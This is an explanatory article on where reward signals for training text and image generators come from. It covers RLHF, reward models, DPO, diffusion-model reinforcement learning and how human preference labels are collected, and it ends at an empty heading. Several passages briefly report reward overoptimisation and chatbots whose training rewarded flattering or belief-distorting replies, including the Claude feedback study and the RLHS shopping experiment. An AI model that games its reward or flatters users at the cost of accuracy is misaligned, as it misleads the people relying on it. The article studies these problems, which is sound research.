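# Where reward signals for training text and image generators come from, and the alternatives to human preference labels

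## What is a reward signal, and how does it train a generator?

A reward signal is a number assigned to the output of a text or image generator, such as an answer to a question or a picture made from a written description. Training adjusts the generator so that its outputs receive higher numbers. Developers do this after a much larger first stage, in which the generator learns from text or images collected mostly from the internet. They use it to turn a model that can continue almost any text into one that answers questions, and to make image generators produce pictures that match the request and look good.

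The best-known source of rewards is human judgment. Recruited annotators compare two outputs for the same prompt and pick the better one, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict their picks. This procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), became widely known after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Developers also take rewards from other AI models, automatic checks and user behaviour, and researchers have tried gaze, facial expressions and brain recordings.

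### What the first stage of training leaves out

A text generator is first trained on a single objective, predicting the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a stretch of text. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), who introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, called this objective "misaligned" because predicting the next token on a web page is a different task from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows the difference with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Both models it compares name George W. Bush. Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large Meta model that has had only the first stage of training, then continues with the governor of Florida, an executive order, a deadline in a gambling law and the calendar of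 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which was trained further, gives the dates of Bush's two terms and stops.

Accurate prediction can even work against the user. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of people believe. A model that predicts human text accurately would repeat the misconception about half the time, but a user wants a model that can recognize it and doesn't assert it.

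Image generators have a similar gap. Most are diffusion models, which are trained by adding random noise to real images and teaching a network to remove it. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and removes it step by step, guided by the prompt. In flow matching, a widely used version, each training example is a mixture, (1 − t) × image + t × noise, for some t between 0 and 1. The network predicts the direction from the image to the noise, and the loss is the squared error of that prediction. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report*, which describes how Alibaba's Qwen team tuned its image generator, point out that this loss does not directly capture composition, texture, consistent style or faithfulness to the prompt. Training also computes the loss on real images with noise added, never on finished images the model has generated. Xu, Liu and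 colleagues (2023), in *ImageReward*, list problems that remain after this training: wrong numbers of objects, duplicated or distorted limbs, styles that most people dislike, and harmful content.

Developers can close part of the gap with supervised fine-tuning, which continues the same kind of training on hand-picked examples. This teaches a text model the question-and-answer format, one token at a time. A reward applies to the whole answer and can mark it as bad, which an example to imitate cannot do. People also often find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an expert answer, as Rafailov and colleagues note.

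### The standard pipeline

InstructGPT is the usual example, though current recipes have more stages. OpenAI hired 40 contractors to write example answers to prompts. It used about 13,000 prompts with such answers to fine-tune GPT-3, its large text generator at the time. The fine-tuned model then produced several answers to each prompt in a second set of 33,000, and the contractors ranked the answers. OpenAI trained the reward model on these rankings. A reward model for text is usually a copy of the generator with a new last layer that outputs a single number instead of the next token.

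The last stage needed no human labels. The generator wrote answers to 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changed the generator's parameters so that high-scoring answers became more probable. The reward model makes this practical because it can score any number of new answers, while a person's choice covers only one pair. Developers can then repeat the cycle with new comparisons of the improved generator's answers.

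The contractors preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When the models were the same size, they chose InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. Contractors who had labelled none of the training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. The results still measure how well the training matched the preferences of one small workforce, as Ouyang and colleagues say.

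A generator that chases the reward alone can move towards text unlike anything the annotators compared, where the reward model's scores mean little. This is one route to overoptimisation, in which the score keeps rising while the real goal stalls or falls. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drift from the starting model and train the generator to maximise

average reward − β × KL(generator, starting model)

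The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ. For a single answer, the penalty is β times the logarithm of how many times more probable training has made that answer. If the answer is now 20 times as probable, the logarithm is about 3, so with β at 0.1 the answer loses 0.3 points of reward. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty keeps the generator to the kinds of answers that the reward model scores accurately. It also preserves variety, since without it the generator may settle on a few high-scoring answers.

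The best possible generator under this objective gives each answer the starting model's probability multiplied by e^(reward/β), rescaled so that all the probabilities sum to one. With β at 1, scoring one point higher than another answer multiplies an answer's odds relative to the other by about 2.7. With β at 0.1, the factor is about 22,000, and the starting model's probabilities have little influence. Lambert reports that many developers now switch off the penalty when they train models to reason, where the reward comes from checking the final answer.

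### From choices to scores

Annotators supply choices, and reinforcement learning needs numbers. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952, links the two. It assumes that every output has a score r and that the chance of a person choosing A over B depends only on the difference d = r(A) − r(B):

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

With equal scores, the chance that people choose A is 50%. A difference of 1 in A's favor gives 1 / (1 + 0.37), or 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. We can also calculate the difference, d, from how often people choose A, because d is the logarithm of the odds. If they choose A 70% of the time, d is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85.

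To fit a reward model, developers have it score the chosen and rejected outputs in each pair and minimise −ln P, where P is the probability of the annotator's choice implied by those scores. The loss is 0.31 if the chosen output scores one point higher than the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores one point lower. The correction to the scores is nearly three times as large in the second case. Over many thousands of pairs, the scores come to reproduce the pattern of choices.

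The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Adding 5 to every score for a prompt changes no prediction, so the scores have no natural zero and a score of 2 does not mean "good". The model also places all outputs for a prompt on a single scale. If people choose A over B 70% of the time and B over C 70% of the time, the score differences add up to 1.69, and the model predicts that people will choose A over C 84% of the time, regardless of how often they actually do. It cannot represent a cycle in which people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

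Some developers avoid the missing-zero problem by asking for ratings. Xu, Gao and colleagues trained one reward model on pairs and another on scores from 1 to 5. The second model assigns a probability to each score, and the reward is the average score weighted by those probabilities. For example, 20% on a 3, 50% on a 4 and 30% on a 5 gives a reward of 4.1. They found that the generator trained with the rating-based model made better-looking images with fewer flaws, and they adopted ratings throughout. The finding is tentative because they show only side-by-side sample images, without reporting how often each generator's were better, and the annotators who compared pairs had different instructions from those who gave ratings.

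### Three ways to use the signal

Policy-gradient training is the reinforcement learning in RLHF ("policy" is that field's word for the model in training). The generator writes several answers to a prompt and the reward model scores them, say at 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. Subtracting the mean, 0.425, gives +0.275, −0.125, +0.075 and −0.225. The algorithm then adjusts the parameters to make answers with positive results more probable and those with negative results less probable, in proportion to the size of each result. Subtracting the mean makes these updates far less noisy. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which OpenAI used for InstructGPT, estimates the expected score with another large network and limits the size of each update. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which is newer and now common, drops that network and compares each answer with its group, as in the example. Both methods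 take a lot of computation because the generator must keep producing new answers during training.

Best-of-n selection doesn't change the generator. The system produces n outputs for a request, scores them all and delivers the one with the highest score; Xu, Liu and colleagues picked the top image out of 64 in this way. The system must repeat this work for every request, and selection can't help when all n outputs are poor. Raising n also makes it more likely that the winner scored highest because of an error in the reward model. Developers can make the gain permanent by fine-tuning the generator on the winning outputs, a method known as rejection sampling. Lambert reports that successful uses have generated 10 to 30 or more outputs per prompt, and that few developers have documented how they do it.

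Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does away with the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues started from the exact form of the best generator given above and turned it round: if the reward determines the best generator, then a generator implies the reward for which it would be best. That implied reward is β × ln(new probability / starting probability), plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The extra term is a sum over every possible answer, which nobody could compute, but it is the same for both answers in a pair and cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula takes their difference. What remains is a loss that developers can calculate directly from labelled pairs:

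loss = −ln σ(β × [ln(new/starting probability of chosen) − ln(new/starting probability of rejected)])

Here σ(d) is the Bradley-Terry formula, 1 / (1 + e^(−d)). Suppose β is 0.1 and training has made the chosen answer ten times as probable and the rejected one a tenth as probable. The bracket is then 4.6 and the implied score difference is 0.46, which amounts to predicting that people will pick the chosen answer 61% of the time. Pairs that the generator still ranks wrongly get the largest updates.

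In the original tests, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or beat PPO at controlling sentiment, summarising and single-turn dialogue. Lambert cites several later comparisons in which reinforcement learning performs slightly better, and suggests two reasons. DPO learns from a fixed set of answers, often written by other models, so it gets no feedback on the generator's current answers. And because the loss depends only on the gap between the two answers, training often lowers the probability of both, the rejected one by more, which may shift probability to answers nobody has judged. DPO remains popular because it is simple to run, and Lambert thinks the starting model and the data matter far more than the choice among its many variants.

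### What changes for images

A text generator assigns a probability to each token, and multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer, which policy gradients and DPO both depend on. This probability is hard to get from a diffusion model. The model produces an image over dozens of denoising steps, and a reward model trained on finished images can score only the final result. *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (Lamba, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) describes the process as a chain of decisions with a single reward after the last one, which makes it hard to tell whether an early or late step caused a fault.

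Reward backpropagation doesn't need the missing probability, because the reward model is a neural network. Training can use calculus to work out how the model's score would change with each pixel and, through the pixels, with each parameter of the generator, then adjust the parameters to raise the score directly. Xu, Liu and colleagues based their method, Reward Feedback Learning (ReFL), on a finding about when during generation the scores become useful. They stopped a 40-step generation at various points, had the generator predict the final image in a single step, and scored the prediction. Up to step 15, every prediction scored badly. Between steps 15 and 30, the better images began to stand out, and after step 30 the scores separated good images from bad ones fairly well.

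ReFL therefore runs the generator without tracking gradients to a random step between 30 and 40, then takes one step with gradients on. It predicts the final image directly from that step, scores it and sends the gradient back through that one step. Always using the last step made training unstable and gave bad results. To slow overfitting, the method mixes in the original denoising loss, which partly acts as a drift penalty. In human and automatic evaluations, ReFL did better than methods that use the reward only to filter or reweight training images.

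Gong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *OneReward*, used a version of this technique at ByteDance to train Seedream 3.0 Fill, an image editor. Their reward model is a vision-language model, which takes both pictures and text as input. It compares the new image with one from the starting model on a named criterion, such as structure or text alignment, and the reward is the probability it gives to the answer "Yes, the new one is better". *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models* (2025) places two other methods, DRaFT and AlignProp, in the same family. All these methods need a reward with a usable gradient, so they can't use a plain count of objects or a user's click unless someone first trains a network to predict it.

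Reinforcement learning over the denoising steps has no such requirement and can use any number as a reward. It needs a probability for each step, but a flow-matching generator normally follows a fixed path from noise to image. Flow-GRPO, a method that Xu, Gao and colleagues describe, therefore adds a controlled amount of randomness, so that each step is a draw from a bell curve with a known centre and width. The generator then makes a group of images for one prompt. The method subtracts the group's mean reward from each image's reward, divides by the group's standard deviation, and assigns the result to every step that produced the image. The drift penalty can be the squared difference between the current model's denoising predictions and the starting model's. Gong and colleagues object that such methods learn more slowly than ReFL, because they estimate the update direction from samples,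 while ReFL computes it by backpropagation.

The Qwen team trained Qwen-Image-2.0-RL with a GRPO-based method, using separate rewards for faithfulness to the prompt, aesthetic quality and portraits, and other rewards for editing. The tuned model scored 78 Elo points higher than its base model in a text-to-image arena and 93 points higher in an image-editing arena. Elo ratings are calculated from head-to-head comparisons and are equivalent to Bradley-Terry scores in different units. On the usual Elo scale, the tuned model would win about 61% of text-to-image comparisons with its base model and 63% of editing comparisons.

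Diffusion-DPO trains on pairs of images without a reward model. It avoids the reinforcement learning stage, which *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), a textbook, describes as unstable and computationally demanding, with several large models needed at once. The method takes a preferred and a rejected image for the same prompt, adds noise to both, and has the generator and a frozen copy of the starting model each predict that noise. The loss falls when the generator improves on the frozen copy by more for the preferred image than for the rejected one. *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) writes out this comparison term by term. Denoising error thus replaces the image's probability, which is unavailable. According to *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026), this substitution is approximate in two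 ways, because training minimises an upper bound on the loss for the whole denoising path and uses ordinary denoising losses in place of the likelihood of each step. D3PO, a variant described in the survey *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (2024), takes noisy images from the generator's own denoising runs instead of adding noise to finished images.

Gong and colleagues object that DPO for images needs a clear winner in each pair, and there is none when one picture is more attractive and the other has better structure. Their own reward model avoids this problem by scoring one criterion at a time. Diffusion-KTO, another variant, learns from single labeled images instead of pairs, which is closer to the thumbs-up or thumbs-down that users of a product give.

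### Where the signal comes from

Training with a reward signal does not require annotators. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) lists corrections, advice in ordinary language and implicit feedback among the forms of human feedback, and cites separate surveys of learning from gestures and from brain signals. Cost is a major reason to look beyond paid comparisons. According to Lambert, open research groups could not afford data budgets of $100,000 to $1 million. Most of the popular open datasets for DPO-style training now contain choices made by AI models. Reward signals differ in who or what produces them and at what stage the generator receives them.

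| Source | Who or what produces the signal | When | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators | People recruited to compare, rank or rate outputs | Before training, or between rounds of it | High. Xu, Liu and colleagues needed two months to gather 136,892 compared pairs of images |
| AI judges | A language or vision-language model that scores or compares outputs | Before training in bulk, or during it | Mostly computing time, plus the work of writing instructions or training the judge. Tülu 3 used about a million preference pairs, according to Lambert |
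| Automatic checks | A program that tests the output, for example a sum or the number of objects in a picture | During training, on every output | Writing the test and finding problems with known answers; each check is then cheap. Tülu 3 used about 10,000 prompts |
| Good examples | People or stronger models that write or select outputs worth imitating | Before training | High when people write them. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts for this stage |
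| User behaviour | Users who react, click, edit, reply or come back | After release, in ordinary use | Little or none for the user; the developer has to record the behaviour and work out what it means |
| Bodily signals | The eyes, face or brain of a person looking at an output | While the person reads or looks | Little deliberate effort for the person, but a camera, eye tracker or brain sensor has to be in place |

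## What would it mean to measure what people prefer?

A person can prefer one chatbot reply to another in at least five senses. They may choose it when they see both, say that they like it, enjoy reading it, keep using the chatbot that wrote it, or endorse it after thinking it over or seeing how its advice turned out. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out that "preference" can mean a disposition to choose something, a liking for it, or a considered judgment in its favour. Developers can turn any of these into a reward, and no one can tell from the resulting number which one they used.

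### One question, three rankings

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether to accept a job in another city and pastes in the contract. Reply A congratulates them and lists reasons to accept. Reply B asks about their hopes and worries and keeps the conversation going. Reply C is short and points out that the person would have to repay the moving allowance if they left the job within two years. The figures below are invented.

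| Reply | Readers who choose it at once | Average time in the conversation | Average rating a week later, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: congratulations | 50% | 4 minutes | 2.1 |
| B: questions | 30% | 15 minutes | 3.2 |
| C: the repayment clause | 20% | 2 minutes | 4.6 |

The order is A, B, C by immediate choice, B, A, C by time spent, and C, B, A by later rating. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to the choices would score A above C by ln(50/20), or about 0.92. With the drift penalty's β at 0.1, the best generator for that reward would raise the odds of A relative to C by a factor of about 9,500. Training on the later ratings would favour C. Time spent is also ambiguous, because the 15 minutes with B could mean that it was helping the person think or that they were struggling to get an answer.

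In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured a gap of this kind with 200 people who shopped with a chatbot's help. Each had a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and had to ask the chatbot which products met it. They rated the service after deciding whether to buy, and again after buyers learned whether their product met the requirement. A chatbot trained on immediate feedback scored 3.74 out of 5 at first and 2.65 afterwards. One trained on feedback given after a simulated outcome scored 3.69 and 3.71. The regret rate, based on whether buyers chose to return the product, was 64% for the first chatbot and 23% for the second. The purchases were imaginary and the training feedback came from a language model, so the experiment shows that the two ratings can differ, but not how often they do in real shops.

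Judgments people make later also miss errors they haven't discovered. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied feedback from users of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Conversations in which Claude risked distorting users' beliefs, or making moral judgments and personal decisions for them, received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The share was much lower in conversations where users had acted on Claude's words, for example by sending a message it had drafted, and often regretted it. But it was above average again where users had come to believe something false.

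The result also depends on when people are asked. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) defines reflective endorsement as how much a person still supports the path taken, judged by the preferences they hold at the end of it. Asking after a week and asking after a year can produce different answers, partly because the person's preferences may have changed in between.

### Preferences that form during questioning

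All of this assumes that people have a preference before anyone asks. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, tested that assumption with 173 students and pairs of bets. In one pair, the safer bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The riskier bet gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The two bets pay almost the same on average, $3.95 and $3.94. The students first chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later, they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet.

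Someone who prefers a bet should ask more for it, but 127 of the students (73%) asked more for the riskier bet in every pair where they had chosen the safer one. Indifference doesn't explain this, because they had described their preferences as equally strong in the pairs they later reversed. Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that people who set a price start from the amount they could win, here $16, and adjust it downwards, while people choosing between two bets have no such starting point.

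Gamblers in a Las Vegas casino did the same, as Slovic recounts in *The Construction of Preference* (1995). Two economists, David Grether and Charles Plott, then set out to discredit the finding. They controlled for a long list of possible flaws and still found the reversals. Other researchers eventually eliminated them in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Slovic concludes that people often construct a preference while answering. He quotes Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler, who in 1990 compared this to a baseball umpire who says his calls are nothing until he makes them.

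The answers used for a reward signal can depend on how the question is asked. Annotators who compare two outputs might order them differently from annotators who rate each one separately. Sometimes annotators may have no preference to measure. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes an annotator who saw the same exchange three times, a "Hello" and a routine greeting in reply, and scored it 10, 50 and 100. The paper distinguishes such answers from weak preferences. If someone picks A over B in 75% of contexts, training can reasonably use that as a weak preference, but averaging answers from people who have no view doesn't produce a preference.

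What people say they want in general may be hard to connect to particular outputs. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed data from 1,396 people who said how much seven qualities, such as factuality and creativity, mattered to them and then rated 29,347 replies. People who cared more about a quality gave higher ratings to models that other participants saw as strong on it, but not to replies that scored well on a text measure designed to capture it. Some of the apparent gap between what people say they want and what they choose may therefore come from the researchers' measures.

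People can also be wrong about their own reasons. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026), participants ranked urgency as their most important reason for wanting help, but urgency had almost no relation to when they chose it. The effort a task required predicted their choices best (a correlation of about 0.6), though they ranked it below urgency.

### Wanting without liking, and using without valuing

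People can pursue things they don't enjoy, so observing their behaviour may not show what they like, even though it avoids the problems of asking them. Until the late 1980s, the neuroscientist Kent Berridge assumed that wanting and liking always went together, as he recalls in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (2018). Most of his field thought that dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, produced pleasure. Experiments on rats changed his mind. According to the review *Reconceptualizing anhedonia*, raising dopamine makes rats run more eagerly towards sweet food and eat more of it, but doesn't reliably change their pleasure reactions.

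Addiction gives another reason to separate wanting from liking. Drug use can make the dopamine system more sensitive. If dopamine produced pleasure, people with an addiction should enjoy the drug more and perhaps need less of it. Robinson and Berridge note in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* that no one describes addiction this way. Rolls, in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (2025), disputes the separation, calling it "apparent" and arguing that the same reward accounts for both the motivation to seek something and the emotion felt on getting it. *Predicting Behavior With Implicit Measures* notes that wanting and liking should generally rise and fall together, with addiction the most prominent exception. Heavy use of a product is thus some evidence that people enjoy it, but that evidence is weakest when the use is compulsive.

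Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, show how this can mislead even a company that cares only about its users' welfare. They compare the company to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips because a guest has emptied it, when the guest was hoping the host would take it away. If the bowl had held salad, the guest would have welcomed the refill.

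Their model gives each user an impulsive side and a reflective side. Each item, such as a post or video, appeals to the impulsive side with probability p. If it does, the user automatically moves on to the next item; otherwise, the reflective side decides whether to stay. After each item, the reflective side still wants more with probability q. Once it stops wanting more, further items have no value to it. An average visit therefore contains 1/(1 − q) wanted items and p/(1 − p) unwanted ones.

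Suppose a wanted item is worth 2 to the user, an unwanted one is worth nothing, and each takes up time worth 1. With q at 0.8 and p at 0.5, the average visit has five wanted items and one unwanted item, for a net benefit of 4. If more satisfying content raises q to 0.875, the average visit has eight wanted items and one unwanted item, and the benefit rises to 7. If more compulsive content instead raises p to 0.8, the average visit has five wanted items and four unwanted ones, and the benefit falls to 1. The average visit grows from six items to nine in both cases, so the company can't tell from its length which change it has made. At p = 0.9 the benefit would be −4, and a user who foresees this stops visiting.

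The model assumes that the reflective side's preferences are the person's real ones. This is a judgment about which preferences should count when a person's preferences conflict, and no record of behaviour can settle it.

### Should preference be the target at all?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that developers should not align AI with people's preferences, even if they could measure those preferences well. A preference ranks one option above another but does not include the reason. People form preferences from values such as honesty or beauty, and a model that learns only the ranking may extend it to new cases in ways those people would reject.

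Values also don't always fit on one scale. Someone may have to choose between a democratic country where they risk poverty and one that offers material security without political freedom. They may think neither option is better without thinking the two are equally good. A reward can't represent this, because either two numbers are equal or one is higher.

Inferring values from choices requires an assumption about how well people choose. The Bradley-Terry model is a case of Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of choosing an option is proportional to e^(kU). U is the option's value to the person, and k measures how reliably they pick the better option. Reversing the signs of both k and U leaves every probability the same, so we can't tell from choices alone whether a person tends to pick what they value or the opposite. Nobody seriously proposes that people generally pick the opposite,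 but the guest with the potato chips shows that it can happen in a particular case.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose instead that each AI system be held to standards suited to its role, such as those of a good assistant, and that the people it affects negotiate those standards. A good assistant would mention the repayment clause even if most people chose the congratulations.

Developers still need evidence, and preferences are often the best they can get. In his lecture *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*, Lambert says developers use them when there is no right answer, as when comparing two poems about a goldfish. In an experiment reported in *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026), people conveyed their preferences better by making choices than by writing prompts, and as few as two choices were as predictive as a prompt.

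This reply supports using preferences as evidence, but it leaves much of the objection to using them as a target unanswered. Role-based standards have a measurement problem too, since somebody has to judge whether a given response meets them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept learning rewards for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade their values off against each other. A developer could partly accommodate both positions by asking annotators which response better meets a stated standard, such as accuracy, instead of which they prefer overall.

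### Four tests for a signal

Construct validity is the degree to which a measurement captures what it is supposed to measure. Psychologists call the thing being measured the construct, and the observable record an indicator. If the construct is satisfaction a week later, the indicator might be a rating or a click. Nobody can observe a preference directly, so researchers have to judge validity from several kinds of indirect evidence.

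One test of a preference signal is whether it agrees with other measures of preference. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 530 people talk to four chatbots, then rank them, rate them, say how engaging each was and state how much they would pay for it. Agreement is stronger evidence when the methods differ, because two ratings given minutes apart can be wrong in the same way. It also matters which sense of preference the other measure captures. Evidence that gaze predicts choice, for instance, doesn't show that it predicts enjoyment.

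A signal should also not track things irrelevant to the preference, such as which reply appeared first. Other influences are harder to classify. Chen and colleagues found that features the survey did not ask about, including length and formatting, were at least as strongly related to ratings as their text measures of the seven qualities. The influence of length partly reflects what people wanted, although it looks like a bias. People who asked for shorter answers in written comments also gave length less weight in their ratings. Developers have to decide which influences count as errors before they can test for them.

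The third test is whether the signal predicts later satisfaction. Return visits are a poor substitute for measuring satisfaction because they are behaviour too, and people return to things they regret. The test's result can also vary with the generator. In Liang and colleagues' experiment, immediate ratings were correlated with how well purchases served participants when they used the chatbot trained with simulated outcomes, but there was no significant correlation when they used the one trained on immediate feedback. Developers therefore need to repeat this test after training.

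Finally, a signal should mean the same thing across people and contexts, a property called measurement invariance. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one annotator may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. Averaging their ratings then mixes answers to three different questions. Asking each annotator again won't reveal the problem, because all three may be consistent; researchers have to interview them or compare how different groups answer related questions. The setting can matter as much as the wording. A paid annotator who compares the three replies about the job has no contract to sign, and may like the congratulations for reasons that would no longer apply if they had to repay the moving allowance.

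## How are human preference labels made, and how far can they be trusted?

To get preference labels, developers usually hire workers, often through a data company, and give them written instructions. Two workers who judge the same pair of outputs typically agree 65% to 80% of the time, compared with 50% if they chose at random. Their labels are a good guide to large differences in quality but a much weaker guide to factual accuracy, which takes effort to check. The workers' tastes also affect the reward. For example, a picture of a face tends to score higher if the face is attractive.

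### Buying labels for a text generator

The method began with simulated robots and video games. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of video clips a second or two long and asked which showed better behaviour. About 900 choices, less than an hour of one person's time, were enough to teach a simulated robot to do backflips. OpenAI later applied the method to text, and for InstructGPT in 2022, contractors ranked four to nine answers to each prompt.

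Labelling is now an industry, and Lambert's textbook chapter *Preference Data* describes how developers buy labels. A developer finds a vendor and agrees on long instructions that set priorities and cover awkward cases. It has to book annotators weeks ahead for subjects in high demand, such as mathematics and programming. The vendor then delivers labels in weekly batches, typically for six weeks. The developer uses the first batches to calibrate the instructions and expects to discard more of these labels than later ones. By the fourth or fifth week, the labels should be visibly improving the model. A contract like this costs about $500,000, which Lambert considers small. He thinks developers have probably spent millions of dollars on labels that no final model used.

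The schedule is tight because labels become less useful as the model changes during training. They help most when annotators have compared outputs from the model in training or a closely related one. Outsiders can check little of this. According to Lambert, as of 2026 nobody has released an open model together with all its human preference data and an account of how they collected it.

In a typical interface, the annotator chats with the model, sees two replies at each turn, and marks their preference on a scale. The conversation continues from the reply they chose. An early Anthropic interface had an eight-point scale, from strongly preferring one reply to strongly preferring the other, with no option for a tie. Anthropic then reduced each rating to a choice between the two replies before training the reward model, which discarded the strength of the preference. Lambert also mentions the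 unresolved question of who should judge. People who write their own prompts know what they wanted, but they may also reward a reply for agreeing with them.

### Labelling images

*Human Preference Score v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023) describes an image-labelling job in unusual detail. The job employed 57 contractors, 50 to label and 7 to check. Candidates attended an orientation and then ranked 300 groups of images as a test. The checkers reviewed at least a tenth of this work, comparing each candidate's favourite image with their own top two. Because tastes differ, candidates who often disagreed with the checkers could still get the job by explaining their choices. Overall, 61% of candidates were hired, and spot checks continued afterwards. The paper reports pay of 20 yuan an hour (a little under $3) for annotators and 25 for checkers, although its datasheet says the annotators preferred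 not to disclose what they earned.

For the training data, one annotator ranked each set of four images made from the same prompt. Annotators were instructed to rank better-looking images higher and to consider faithfulness to the prompt only when images were about equally attractive. In one example, the prompt asks for a cat with two horns, but the image that should win has elf ears instead, because its rival is blurry and badly formed. A reward model trained on these rankings learns both this rule and the annotators' own tastes.

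For the ImageReward dataset, Xu, Liu and colleagues had annotators first flag problems in the prompt, then rate each image for its match with the prompt, its fidelity and its harmlessness, and finally rank the images. Inspectors double-checked every annotation and sent invalid ones back.

Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023), in *Pick-a-Pic*, collected preferences through a web app instead of hiring annotators. Users generated images from their own prompts. The app showed two images, the user picked one or declared a tie, and a new image replaced the rejected one. The team banned users who judged implausibly fast and capped the number of interactions per user. These users knew what they had hoped to see, which a hired annotator has to guess from the prompt. But the team had less control over what people judged. Wu and colleagues calculate that 35% of the examples come from prompts that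 occur more than 50 times each.

### Pairs, ratings and marked regions

A developer can also ask annotators to rate a single output. The survey *Bridging the Gap* (2023) warns that annotators who see a text on its own may not think of better alternatives and so rate it too highly. One compromise is to show two answers side by side and have annotators rate each separately. When annotators choose between outputs instead, allowing ties seems to help. Kirstain and colleagues found that showing two images with a tie option gave better agreement and kept users more engaged than showing two or four images without one.

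Gong and colleagues collected labels for their image editor by having annotators pick the best and worst of several images on each criterion separately. They dropped the comparison on any criterion where the images barely differed. The dataset for *EditReward* (2025), a reward model for image editing, contains about 200,000 expert annotations with scores on several dimensions.

Annotators can give still more detail by marking where an image went wrong, though each mark takes longer than a click. In *Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation*, Liang, He and colleagues (2024) asked annotators to mark the implausible parts of 18,000 generated images and the prompt words each image had missed. They trained a model to predict these marks, then used its predictions to choose which parts of an image to regenerate.

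### The main image datasets

Four datasets and the reward models trained on them dominate research on image preferences. *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) introduced the newest, HPDv3, which adds images from newer generators and high-quality photographs to Wu and colleagues' data. Between 9 and 19 annotators judged each pair of images. To qualify, an annotator had to match professional artists' choices on at least 16 of 20 test pairs. The dataset also includes choices that users of the image generator Midjourney made in ordinary use.

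| Dataset and reward model | Who chose | Comparisons | Accuracy on the dataset's own test choices | Accuracy on HPDv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | Annotators from a data company | 136,892 | 65.1% | 58.6% |
| Pick-a-Pic, PickScore | Users of a research web app | 583,747 in training | 70.5% (ties earn half a point) | 65.6% |
| HPDv2, HPSv2 | 57 contractors | 798,090 | 83.3% | 65.3% |
| HPDv3, HPSv3 | 9 to 19 annotators per pair, plus Midjourney users | 1.17 million | 76.9% | 76.9% |

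The scores in the fourth column depend heavily on how hard each test is. ImageReward's pairs all come from versions of one generator, Stable Diffusion, so the images are often close in quality. HPDv2's test set mixes nine generators, some far better than others. Wu and colleagues also chose their training settings by accuracy on that test set, which raises the 83.3% somewhat. Random guessing scores 56.8% on Pick-a-Pic because a tie earns half a point.

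Several of these models predict a person's choice better than another person can. PickScore is 70.5% accurate, compared with 68.0% for human judges, who were friends and colleagues of the researchers and had not written the prompts. HPSv2 is 83.3% accurate, compared with 78.1% for one annotator predicting another. A model trained on many people's choices can gain this advantage just by learning the majority view. Suppose 80% of people prefer image A to image B. A model that always picks A is right 80% of the time. A second person matches the first only 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), because they have a one-in-five chance of preferring B themselves.

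The last column shows that the older models transfer poorly to newer images. HPSv2 falls from 83% to 65%, a large drop for a model that developers use to score generators absent from its training data. More and better labels explain only part of HPSv3's lead. When Ma and colleagues trained CLIP, the older image-and-text model underlying HPSv2 and PickScore, on their new data, it reached 63.5%, while a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters reached 76.3% on the same data.

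### Why annotators disagree

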